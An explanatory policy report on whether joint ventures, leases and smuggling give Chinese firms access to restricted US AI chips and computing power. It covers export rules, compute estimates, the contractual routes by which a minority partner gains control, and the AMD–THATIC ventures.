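# Joint ventures as a route to AI chips and computing power for Chinese firms

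## What do US chip controls cover, and where do joint ventures come in?

A joint venture is a company that two or more firms own together, sharing its capital, profits and management. Data-centre developers often work this way, with one partner supplying the land and power and another the money or customers. The United States restricts sales of its most powerful AI chips to Chinese firms, including their subsidiaries abroad. A joint venture outside China in which a Chinese firm holds only part of the shares may still be able to buy those chips lawfully, so such ventures have become a question for American export policy. The Chinese partner can gain the use of the chips without owning them, through shares, loans or contracts, or by running the servers.

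How often this happens is unclear. The documented arrangements between Chinese firms and foreign data centres are mostly leases and financing deals, and no public case proves that a joint venture gave an undeclared user access to the computing power of lawfully bought chips.

### The chips, and the military case for restricting them

The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which do many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built them to draw images, but they also suit AI training, which consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. Training a large model can take thousands of GPUs linked together for weeks or months, and running the finished model for its users takes more. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known ones. The US controls its A100, H100 and H200 (oldest to newest), as well as the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China by slowing the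 links between chips to comply with the first set of limits.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the controls are meant to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to frustrate "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of turning commercial advances to military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, justifies them with its finding that advanced chips could help with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The agency's examples include nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.

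Most of the evidence that the Chinese military wants these chips comes from its own procurement documents. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on thousands of these documents, which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. In some, the PLA asks for the chips themselves. In May 2025, for example, a military laboratory wanted sixteen H100s for electromagnetic and infrared modelling. In others, the PLA asks for AI models that Chinese companies trained on American chips. One unit requested a system built on a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. The PLA also sought a DeepSeek-based command system for a cluster of unmanned vehicles.

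The corporate-data company WireScreen reviewed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025 for *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Over 540 of them name a specific chip model, and 177 name the A100. WireScreen does not claim that Nvidia knew of the transactions. The Wire China found that at least 23 Chinese companies in Nvidia's partner network had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted or military-linked buyers, though not every deal involved Nvidia products and a winning bid does not prove a delivery. Reuters reported the most recent case in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s from a Chinese reseller in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000).

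Nvidia plays down the Chinese military's use of its chips, partly by arguing that small quantities, such as these two chips, matter little. Its co-founder Jensen Huang has also said the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* identified seven military-linked universities seeking H200s, but found no evidence of export violations in the records it reviewed. Nvidia responded that it was "silly" to think the Chinese military would depend on a few dozen second-hand GPUs when China has plenty of its own. Responding to the WireScreen findings in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips*, an Nvidia spokesperson said advanced AI systems usually take at least a hundred thousand chips.

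This argument does not refute the claim that the PLA seeks American chips, because the PLA's requests for them are public and specific. It is a fairly good reply to the claim that the PLA depends on them, since McFaul and Bresnick concede that their documents cannot show how much the PLA uses the chips and that many of the tenders require domestic technology.

But the PLA can also benefit from American chips indirectly, regardless of how many it buys. A commercial lab could train a model on thousands of American GPUs, and the military could then adopt the model. This is the argument relevant to joint ventures, because the Chinese partner would normally be a commercial firm. However, nobody has measured how much worse the Chinese models would be without American chips, which weakens the argument. DeepSeek, the standard example of such a lab, used H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to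 China until late 2023.

### Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

The dispute has reached the courts in the case of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. In June 2026 the Pentagon added it to the list of "Chinese military companies" required by Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives brief grounds for the decision. It states that Alibaba is indirectly affiliated with the commission that supervises China's state-owned companies, and is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which in the Pentagon's view makes it a contributor to military-civil fusion. The entry for Baidu, the search company, uses the same words. Neither entry mentions chips, AI models or any work for the PLA. The published listing is therefore weak evidence that Alibaba's computing power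 reaches the Chinese military, though the Pentagon may have other evidence.

Alibaba denies any military ties. It sued on 23 June, arguing that the designation is unconstitutionally vague and came without due process, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). It also challenged a related law that bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also work for listed firms. On 26 October a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction that blocks only the lobbying rule as it applies to Alibaba, so the company stays on the list while the case continues, as Baptista and Chen report in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (2026). Other firms have got further in challenging their listings. In August the biotech company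 WuXi AppTec won an injunction that blocked its listing, and an appeals court found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not support the Pentagon's conclusion about it.

The Pentagon's list restricts defence contracts with the listed companies and, from 2027, indirect purchases of their products. Whether Alibaba may buy an H100 depends on where the company is headquartered, not on this list.

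### The terms of the rules

The US chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They restrict buyers partly by country. Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, includes Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. Macau is outside the group, so the chip rules name it separately. A company is restricted if it or its *ultimate parent* (the company at the top of its chain of owners) is headquartered in any of these places. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore restricted, even though Singapore is not in the group. A partly Chinese joint venture may also be restricted, depending on an ownership test that is less clear than it looks.

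The Entity List names organisations that BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. Northwestern Polytechnical has been on the list since 2001. An *end-use control* instead requires a licence based on how the goods will be used, wherever they are sent.

The regulations also distinguish three kinds of movement. Suppose a joint venture (the "example venture"), owned 80% by a Malaysian firm and 20% by a Chinese one, has a data centre in Malaysia with 4,000 H100s. If an American supplier ships servers to it from California, that is an *export*. If a dealer in Singapore sends it servers that came from the United States, that is a *reexport*, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the venture later transfers the servers to another Malaysian company, or puts them to a different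 end use, that is an *in-country transfer*, even though they haven't crossed a border. All three can require a licence. US jurisdiction also extends to some chips that never enter the United States, because the foreign direct product rules cover certain goods made abroad with US technology.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to matter, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is

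TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits.

An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The October 2023 rule, which introduced the measure, set its main threshold at 4,800.

Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip's score from depending on the precision its maker chooses to advertise. The H100 does about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, 1,979 trillion, but 1,979 × 8 gives almost exactly the same total. The score must use the "dense" speed, not the figure twice as high that Nvidia also publishes, which assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros.

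TPP measures theoretical peak processing performance and doesn't account for memory, which matters a great deal for running trained models. BIS added a memory bandwidth limit when it relaxed its policy for some chips in January 2026. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a chip for China now qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory, is under both limits.

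For a whole data centre the chips' scores add up. The example venture has 4,000 × 15,824, or about 63.3 million TPP.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. It tightened the limits a year later and, from 17 November 2023, extended them to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have rationed chips across most countries, but in May 2025 the new administration said it would not enforce the rule. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed firms, then suspended that change for a year in November. It introduced case-by-case review for the H200 in January 2026. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that the headquarters rule still applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*,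 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers the remote use of chips as well as their shipment.

### Four ways to get the computing power

A Chinese firm can lawfully buy the chips with a licence. A US official told Congress in July 2026 that a small number of H200 sales had gone through. By then, the main obstacle was that Beijing was blocking Chinese companies from importing them. When a Chinese university buys H200s from a reseller inside China, the sale may be legal under Chinese law, but it doesn't show how the chips left the United States or who had a licence.

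A Chinese firm can have restricted chips smuggled in. The American research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It considers this almost certainly an undercount. In one case alone, US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Physically moving chips to a forbidden place or recipient is called *diversion*. It is illegal even if the first sale, say to a dealer in Malaysia, looked legal.

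A Chinese firm can rent computing power, an arrangement called *compute as a service*. The customer sends its work over a network and gets the results back, while the chips stay in the provider's data centre. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because nothing is shipped to the user, as WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top chip importers as data centres there began serving Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Renting can also be cheap. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school paid about 441,000 yuan for each of two seven-month contracts on servers with eight H200s, roughly what its management school paid for a single chip. The data centre may have bought its GPUs lawfully,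 but since November 2026 large-scale use by a Chinese company has required a licence, and BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered such arrangements.

A Chinese firm can also take a share in a venture that owns the chips. The venture's purchase can also be lawful, provided it does not itself count as a Chinese buyer, tells its supplier the truth about its owners and users, and holds any licence it needs (since November 2026, shipments to Malaysia generally need one). The risk is *redirection*, in which the chips stay at their declared location but someone other than the declared user gets the computing power. Customs checks and a count of the GPUs would not detect this.

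The Chinese partner's 20% stake in the example venture does not determine how many of the 4,000 GPUs the partner can use. A proportional share would be 800, but it might use none or all of them, depending on its contracts.

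## Why form a joint venture when computing power can be rented?

Until November 2026, renting GPUs abroad gave a Chinese firm most of the benefits of a minority stake in a data centre, without tying up capital or raising questions about who owned the buyer. That is probably why most of the documented cases are leases. A stake makes more sense for a firm that wants a say in how the data centre runs, or that fears losing its lease.

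### Five rental deals

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rents about 2,300 GPUs in Jakarta from the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. The GPUs are Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and the US does not let Nvidia sell them to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation, the American server maker Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat before Indosat had bought the servers. After INF Tech signed a contract, Indosat bought 32 racks of 72 chips each for about $100 million, and the servers were in its data centre by October 2025. Lawyers considered the deal legal. The buyer was Indonesian, and neither it nor INF Tech was on the US Entity List. INF Tech said it did no military research.

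ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the customer in a much larger Malaysian deal. The provider, Aolani Cloud, was founded in late 2023 and has a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Its investors include the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures. Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. In March 2026 the Journal reported plans for about 36,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, with hardware costing more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani would own and operate the chips. But it had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and it was unclear who was funding the expansion, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

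There is no public evidence that ByteDance is paying for the hardware. If it were, it would be closer to an investor than a renter, but Aolani says its customers neither own the chips nor have claims over them. Nvidia defended the deal as lawful, saying the export rules allow such clouds outside China "by design". ByteDance was not on the Entity List, and chip shipments to Malaysia usually didn't need a licence at the time.

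Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, has rented computing power in several countries. In December 2025 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips from Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, counts the deal among rentals that were legal under US law.

Tencent and ByteDance are also customers of Nscale, a British company that Nvidia partly funds. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* cites a Financial Times report of 1 December 2026 that Nscale's agreements with Chinese customers cover at least 30 megawatts and are worth about $3 billion. Tencent is to get about 6,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell model, at an Indonesian site due to open in early 2027. They would use nearly half of the site's initial 24 megawatts, according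 to Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance*.

ByteDance uses Nscale's data centres in Iceland and Norway. Its Singapore subsidiary, Spring, has access to 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at the Norwegian one. Spring provided $24 million of Nscale's $33 million revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The Norwegian arrangement was legal when Nscale made it, and as a British company Nscale historically faced looser export rules than American cloud providers. Providers like Nscale now need a licence to keep serving large Chinese customers, and some have until 17 February 2027 to get one, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

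Oracle, the American software and cloud company, cancelled the biggest of the five deals a month after it became public. It had agreed to lease Tencent about 100,000 advanced chips in several Southeast Asian data centres for five years, at an estimated $7 billion. Tencent was to pay about 30% upfront, and US rules still allowed such leases, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026). Before the cancellation, US officials raised concerns with Oracle, and officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, asked Tencent to support Chinese chips, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). This account of the cancellation comes from the Financial Times's unnamed sources. Reuters could not verify it at the time, and neither company commented.

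BIS's later interpretation of the 2023 rule makes the legality of these deals less certain than it seemed when the companies signed them. None of the reports describes the Chinese customer as a shareholder in the company that owns the chips.

### Estimates of rented and smuggled computing power

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by that of an H100. A B200 equals about 2.5 H100s by this measure, so Aolani's planned cluster would equal about 90,000.

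The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access to data centres abroad supplies 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The institute counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and overseas cloud capacity. It put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a million of them rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. It expected rented capacity to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The institute was also urging Washington to restrict overseas rentals, so its forecast presumably assumes unchanged rules.

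The 24% is less exact than it looks, because nobody has a full list of Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, shows how much guesswork is involved. It lists the known overseas clusters and gives each a range of possible sizes, wide for ByteDance's use of an Oracle site in Johor, Malaysia, and narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count is public. It then adds a multiplier for undiscovered clusters and runs a simulation that repeatedly draws random values from these ranges. The median was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. All four big American cloud companies declined to say how much of their capacity serves firms headquartered in China.

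That figure was more than a third of the article's total for China. By November, the same newsletter, ChinaTalk, had a new model and put the share at about a fifth in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Other assumptions give far wider ranges. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts Chinese rentals anywhere between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The institute's 24% is a plausible middle guess, and it would be unwise to treat it as more than that.

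Rented chips may also matter more than their share of the total suggests. Chinese labs seem able to use them for large training runs, since Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to the April article, this was doubtful because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a reader pointed out that distance should not prevent training. In its November estimate, ChinaTalk counted only computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. The rented share rose to a third on this measure because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

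The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which concluded with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. On the export side, Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted them for false or exaggerated claims and scaled them up for undetected cases, assuming that 10% to 80% of diversion comes to light. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each might sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which are close enough to lend the estimate some support.

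But both estimates are fragile. About nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and prosecutors have not proved most of the allegations in court. Trade records offer a partial check. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Institute for Progress's 22% equals about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, which is compatible with Epoch AI's range for a year earlier.

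Neither organisation's estimate counts joint ventures separately. If the example venture let its Chinese partner use its 4,000 H100s in Malaysia, the chips would count as remote access, together with ordinary leases. They would count as smuggled if someone shipped the servers to Shenzhen. The large totals are therefore not evidence of how common joint ventures are.

### What a stake adds to a lease

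The Chinese partner in the example venture would need a contract to use the GPUs, whatever its stake. Such a contract amounts to a lease, which the partner could have signed without buying the shares. Leases can also be long. Tan reports that Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, roughly as long as the chips are likely to stay useful. A customer can also get a provider to buy servers specially for it, as INF Tech's deal illustrates.

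A stake may help more when capacity is scarce, because a part-owner could press the venture to expand or to serve it first. Strong demand in Southeast Asia had led to higher prices, longer contracts and bigger advance payments by November, according to 24 Chasa's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма*. However, tenants can also pay for priority. Tencent's advance payment to Oracle would have been about $2.1 billion, enough to finance a large part of the hardware without Tencent taking a stake.

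Tencent would not obviously have saved money by buying chips instead of renting them. The Oracle lease costs $70,000 per chip over five years, or $14,000 a year (about $1.60 an hour). Aolani's planned hardware would cost about $69,000 per chip before electricity, buildings and staff. The comparison is rough because Oracle's chips may have been cheaper models.

Part-ownership changes the sums only slightly. Suppose the Chinese partner in the example venture rents 2,000 of the GPUs at the Oracle price, for $28 million a year. If 30% of that is profit and the venture pays it all out, the partner gets back its 20% share of the profit:

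$28 million × 0.30 × 0.20 = $1.68 million.

This is a 6% discount. The partner would also earn a fifth of the profit on the other 2,000 GPUs, but that is an ordinary return on an investment in chips that lose value quickly.

A better reason for a stake is influence over operations. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue, which must have given it some bargaining power. But Nscale had borrowed $105 million from the Australian bank Macquarie, partly to buy GPUs. Because of Spring's link to ByteDance, the bank required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations". An ordinary tenant can do little about such a condition except rent elsewhere. A shareholder with the right contract could help choose the managers and the firm that runs the servers, and perhaps who sees the usage records. A Chinese company might want these powers for ordinary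 commercial reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but they would also make redirection easier.

Ownership might also protect against cancellation. Oracle dropped Tencent although the lease was lawful, and a company part-owned by Tencent would presumably have resisted for longer. But such a company would still depend on American suppliers for new chips, repairs and software, and the US government can put pressure on them too. In 2024 it made the Emirati AI company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, to keep its access to Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder. The parallel is not exact, because G42 was the investor, but the case suggests that an ownership link can put a supply of chips at risk.

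A tenant can also leave more easily than a shareholder. Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models, abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia after the November rule, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. If it had bought a stake instead, it would have needed a buyer for its shares in a data centre that had just lost its main customer.

Renting also used to be less visible to regulators. ByteDance's use of the Norwegian data centre became known only because Nscale applied to list its shares in the United States. Nscale's main filing did not mention ByteDance or Spring, but a supporting document, the Macquarie loan agreement, named Spring as a significant customer. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was still mapping how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips abroad.

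A declared shareholding is harder to overlook than a rental, because a supplier has to ask who owns its customer to know whether it may ship the chips at all. Tan warns, however, that anonymous shell companies can hide a *beneficial owner*, the person or firm that ultimately owns or profits from a company. For a firm that didn't conceal its ownership, renting was the more discreet choice until November, when BIS began to expect data centres to answer questions about their customers.

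### Do tighter rental rules push firms towards joint ventures?

One argument for expecting joint ventures is that Chinese firms rented computing power because it was easy, and now that large rentals need a licence, they will look for another way to use the same chips, such as taking a share in the company that owns them.

The licence requirement depends on who uses the chips, and a Chinese partner in a joint venture is still a Chinese user. ChinaTalk puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s, so even the partner's proportional share of the example venture's capacity, 800 GPUs, would exceed it. Other obstacles apply regardless of who owns the data centre. Nvidia's distributors have reportedly told customers that they won't sell to companies that rent any computing power to Chinese businesses, and Nvidia had already limited how much of their service its cloud customers could sell to Chinese companies.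 An openly declared venture would therefore give its Chinese partner almost no advantage under the new rule.

The Chinese partner might benefit from redirection if the venture told its suppliers that its customers were Malaysian. But a middleman could rent the GPUs under its own name and pass on the access, which would require no shareholding and much less money. A joint venture would be the better disguise only if the Chinese firm needed lasting control of the servers.

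Reports on the aftermath of the rule also don't point to joint ventures. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* mentions middlemen who might lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan, H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong, and a shift to Chinese chips. Alibaba expects to train more of its models on hardware from its subsidiary T-Head, and Tencent has admitted that its model training will slow down. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that Chinese labs may rent in Virginia instead, since the rule does not currently cover data centres in the United States.

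This silence is weak evidence, because the rule is only about two weeks old and companies can take months to negotiate a joint venture. Joint ventures may also become easier to arrange. The region now has more computing capacity than it can use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, and a data-centre owner that has lost its Chinese tenants might welcome a new investor, including a Chinese one. No public case of this has emerged.

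There is better evidence that Chinese firms wanted to own chips abroad before the rental rule existed. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a disclosure by the US House of Representatives on 19 November. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips would have added about as much computing power as Chinese firms rent in total. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them.

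The two companies had thus sought ownership while renting was still widely considered legal, so the new rule cannot have caused their interest in ownership. They also applied openly for the chips, to use in their own data centres. If either now turned to minority stakes, the failure of those applications would explain the change at least as well as the rental rule. Evidence that the rental rule was the cause would have to come from a firm that had been content to rent, lost its lease, and then bought into a data centre of about the same size.

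## How can a partner with few shares control a venture's GPUs?

Who gets to use a data centre's GPUs depends mostly on the venture's contracts and on the people who run it from day to day, and a minority partner can negotiate for influence over both. Shareholders rarely vote on the matter, so a partner with 20% of the shares can have a say in it even though the owner of the other 80% would win any ordinary vote.

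Lawyers often define control broadly for this reason. An old contract of the chip designer AMD defines it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares or voting rights, "by contract, or otherwise". Chinese antitrust law also covers control that one company gains over another by contract, as China's Ministry of Commerce noted in a 2018 decision. The US export rules use their own test for control.

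### The finances of the example venture

Suppose the example venture pays $160 million for its 4,000 H100s and their servers, or $40,000 per GPU. Its owners put in $40 million of share capital in proportion to their stakes. The Chinese partner supplies the other $120 million as an advance payment for computing power. In return, it gets the right to 60% of the venture's GPU-hours for five years (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour). It also takes security over the servers, so it can have them sold to recover its money if the venture fails to deliver.

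| | Malaysian firm | Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 80% | 20% |
| Payment for shares | $32 million | $8 million |
| Advance payment | none | $120 million |
| Share of the money for the servers | 20% | 80% |
| Reserved GPU-hours | none | 60% |

The Chinese partner supplies ($8 million + $120 million) ÷ $160 million = 80% of the money but holds only 20% of the shares. The Malaysian firm still has 80% of the votes and gets 80% of any profit the venture pays out.

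The partner's yearly allowance is

4,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 0.60 = about 21 million GPU-hours.

This is the output of 2,400 GPUs running all year, three times the partner's proportional share of 800. If the contract lets the partner choose when to take its hours, it could instead use all 4,000 GPUs for 219 days and finish a large training run sooner.

The price alone would not show that the Chinese partner was secretly the real owner. The partner gets about 105 million GPU-hours over five years for its $120 million, or $1.14 each, compared with about $1.60 in Tencent's cancelled lease with Oracle. At the Oracle price, paid at the end of each year, it would pay $33.6 million a year, or $168 million in total. Paying $120 million up front instead amounts to earning a return of about 12% a year, which seems reasonable for lending to a new company whose main asset loses value quickly.

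### Sources of control

The board of directors makes the main decisions between shareholder meetings. If the owners divided five board seats in proportion to their shares, the Chinese partner would get one. The shareholders' agreement could give that director a veto over certain decisions, such as the budget, new borrowing or large customer contracts. It could also make board meetings valid only if that director attends, so the partner could block decisions by keeping the director away.

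A veto can only block decisions, so the partner couldn't use it to order the venture to hand over more GPUs. But it could get a similar result by vetoing every big contract with another customer. The example venture has the equivalent of 1,600 GPUs left to sell, and those vetoes would leave it with idle machines and the partner as the obvious buyer.

Board rights also depend on local law. Datenna's *Joint venture* (2022) describes a server company in China owned 30% by Supermicro's Dutch branch and 70% by the Chinese firm Fiberhome. An amendment to Chinese company law had moved decisions in joint ventures from the board to the shareholders. This favours the majority, so a minority partner that relied on board seats alone could lose much of its influence.

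Under a *management contract*, one of the partners or an outside firm runs daily operations, including hiring staff, scheduling maintenance and dealing with customers. The owners can set limits and ask for reports, but the manager will usually know more about the site than they do. Replacing the manager can also be slow if the contract runs for years and allows termination only for serious failures. A manager with administrator rights on the servers can directly affect who uses them.

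The right to appoint key staff, such as the general manager or the head of operations, can have much the same effect. These people normally owe their loyalty to the venture, but they may listen most closely to the partner that decides whether to reappoint them.

The advance payment gives the Chinese partner leverage mainly because the venture has already spent the money. If the partner uses its credit evenly, at $24 million a year, $72 million is left after two years. A Malaysian owner that wanted to end the arrangement would have to refund that amount, almost twice the venture's share capital. To raise the money, it would need a new lender or another customer willing to pay in advance.

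Paying in advance also puts the Chinese partner at risk, because it can no longer withhold payment when the service is bad. Security over the servers makes up for this. Suppose the venture collapses after two years, has no other creditors, and sells the servers for $80 million, half of what they cost. The partner takes its $72 million first. The Malaysian firm, which put in $32 million, gets $6.4 million of the remaining $8 million. The risk of such a loss would give it a strong reason to keep the partner satisfied.

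A loan works similarly, except that the venture repays it in cash. Lenders usually add conditions, such as limits on new debt, a right to inspect the business or the kind of monitoring Macquarie required of Nscale.

Lenders may also want the business to be able to keep running under someone else. AMD's *License Agreement* for a plant in Saxony names the lending banks, any receiver of the plant and any buyer of it as beneficiaries. A similar clause might let the example venture's Chinese partner influence who took over the data centre after a default. The partner would probably need a US licence to take the H100s itself, so its security would be more useful as a threat or as a way to bring in a friendlier owner. Alibaba's security over assets of the cloud company Megaspeed raises the same issue.

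For a Chinese AI company, the right to capacity is the most valuable of these rights because it provides the computing power itself. Most of the others protect that right or help the partner get more capacity. The strength of the right depends on details such as whether the partner has priority when servers break down, can renew after five years, and can pass its hours on to other users.

Finally, a partner can control technology the venture needs. The Chinese partner might own the software that divides the GPUs among customers and license it to the venture on condition that the partner's engineers maintain it. The venture would then have trouble replacing the software, even though it could replace its managers.

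### AMD's ventures with THATIC

AMD's joint ventures in China are a well-documented case in which control did not match shareholdings. In early 2016, AMD set up two linked companies in Chengdu with Tianjin Haiguang (THATIC), a Chinese firm now called Hygon. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker and military supplier, backed the Chinese side of the deal. AMD contributed designs for x86 processors, the general-purpose chips in most servers and personal computers.

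According to the Ministry of Commerce, AMD held 51% of one company and THATIC 49%. In the other, THATIC held 70% and AMD 30%. *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'* (O'Keeffe and Spegele, 2019) reports that the AMD-majority company licensed AMD's designs and managed production, while the Chinese-majority company designed and sold the products that used those designs. AMD thus kept a majority in the company that handled its designs, while the Chinese side could present the finished chips as domestic.

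A parent normally *consolidates* a company it controls, which means adding that company's sales and debts to its own accounts. Yet AMD consolidated neither venture, even though it owned 51% of one. In its *10-Q* (2019), a quarterly report to investors, AMD explained that it lacked "unilateral power" over the ventures' sales, manufacturing and product development. AMD had received its shares in exchange for patents, and its partner was responsible for financing both companies. Hygon holds the other 49% of the 51% company, but its accounts for 2025 list that company as a subsidiary, meaning one that Hygon controls.

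The two reports are six years apart, with a US blacklisting in between, so the balance of power may have shifted over that time. AMD's majority probably also helped protect its designs, even if it didn't let AMD decide what the ventures made or sold. Still, the case is good evidence that a 51% stake does not always bring control of the business.

The majority stake didn't bring much profit either. In 2025 the company in which Hygon held 49% made a profit of 28 million yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion, a margin of 0.6%. The company in which it held 70% made 3.7 billion yuan on 11.7 billion, or 31%. AMD's return came mainly from its licences, for which the ventures agreed to pay $293 million plus royalties. The example venture could also benefit one partner by contracting to sell it GPU-hours below the market price, which would leave less profit for the shareholders.

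Current and former national-security officials told O'Keeffe and Spegele they believed AMD had used two companies to get around US rules. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, had no clear power over an overseas venture that did not give a foreign firm control of an American business. AMD had also removed the parts of the chip that would have needed an export licence, such as encryption.

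AMD denied that it had structured the deal to evade the rules. In a statement printed in full in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, AMD said it had briefed several US agencies from 2015 and none had objected. AMD also said the Commerce Department had told it that the technology was not restricted. In 2017 the department warned AMD that it suspected a violation, but O'Keeffe and Spegele report no finding that AMD broke the law.

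BIS added THATIC and both ventures to the Entity List in June 2019, and Fortune (2019) said this effectively ended the venture. But the Chinese partner kept what it had learned. When it listed its shares, Hygon (2022) told investors that AMD had stopped providing technical services, that Hygon had since developed new products itself, and that nothing had yet stopped it from using the licensed technology. AMD recorded $12 million in royalties from the ventures in 2021. Hygon's revenue rose from 2.3 billion yuan that year to 14.4 billion in 2025. In December 2025, it dropped a planned $16 billion takeover of Sugon, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Chip Heavyweight Abandons Acquisition of Server Firm* (2025).

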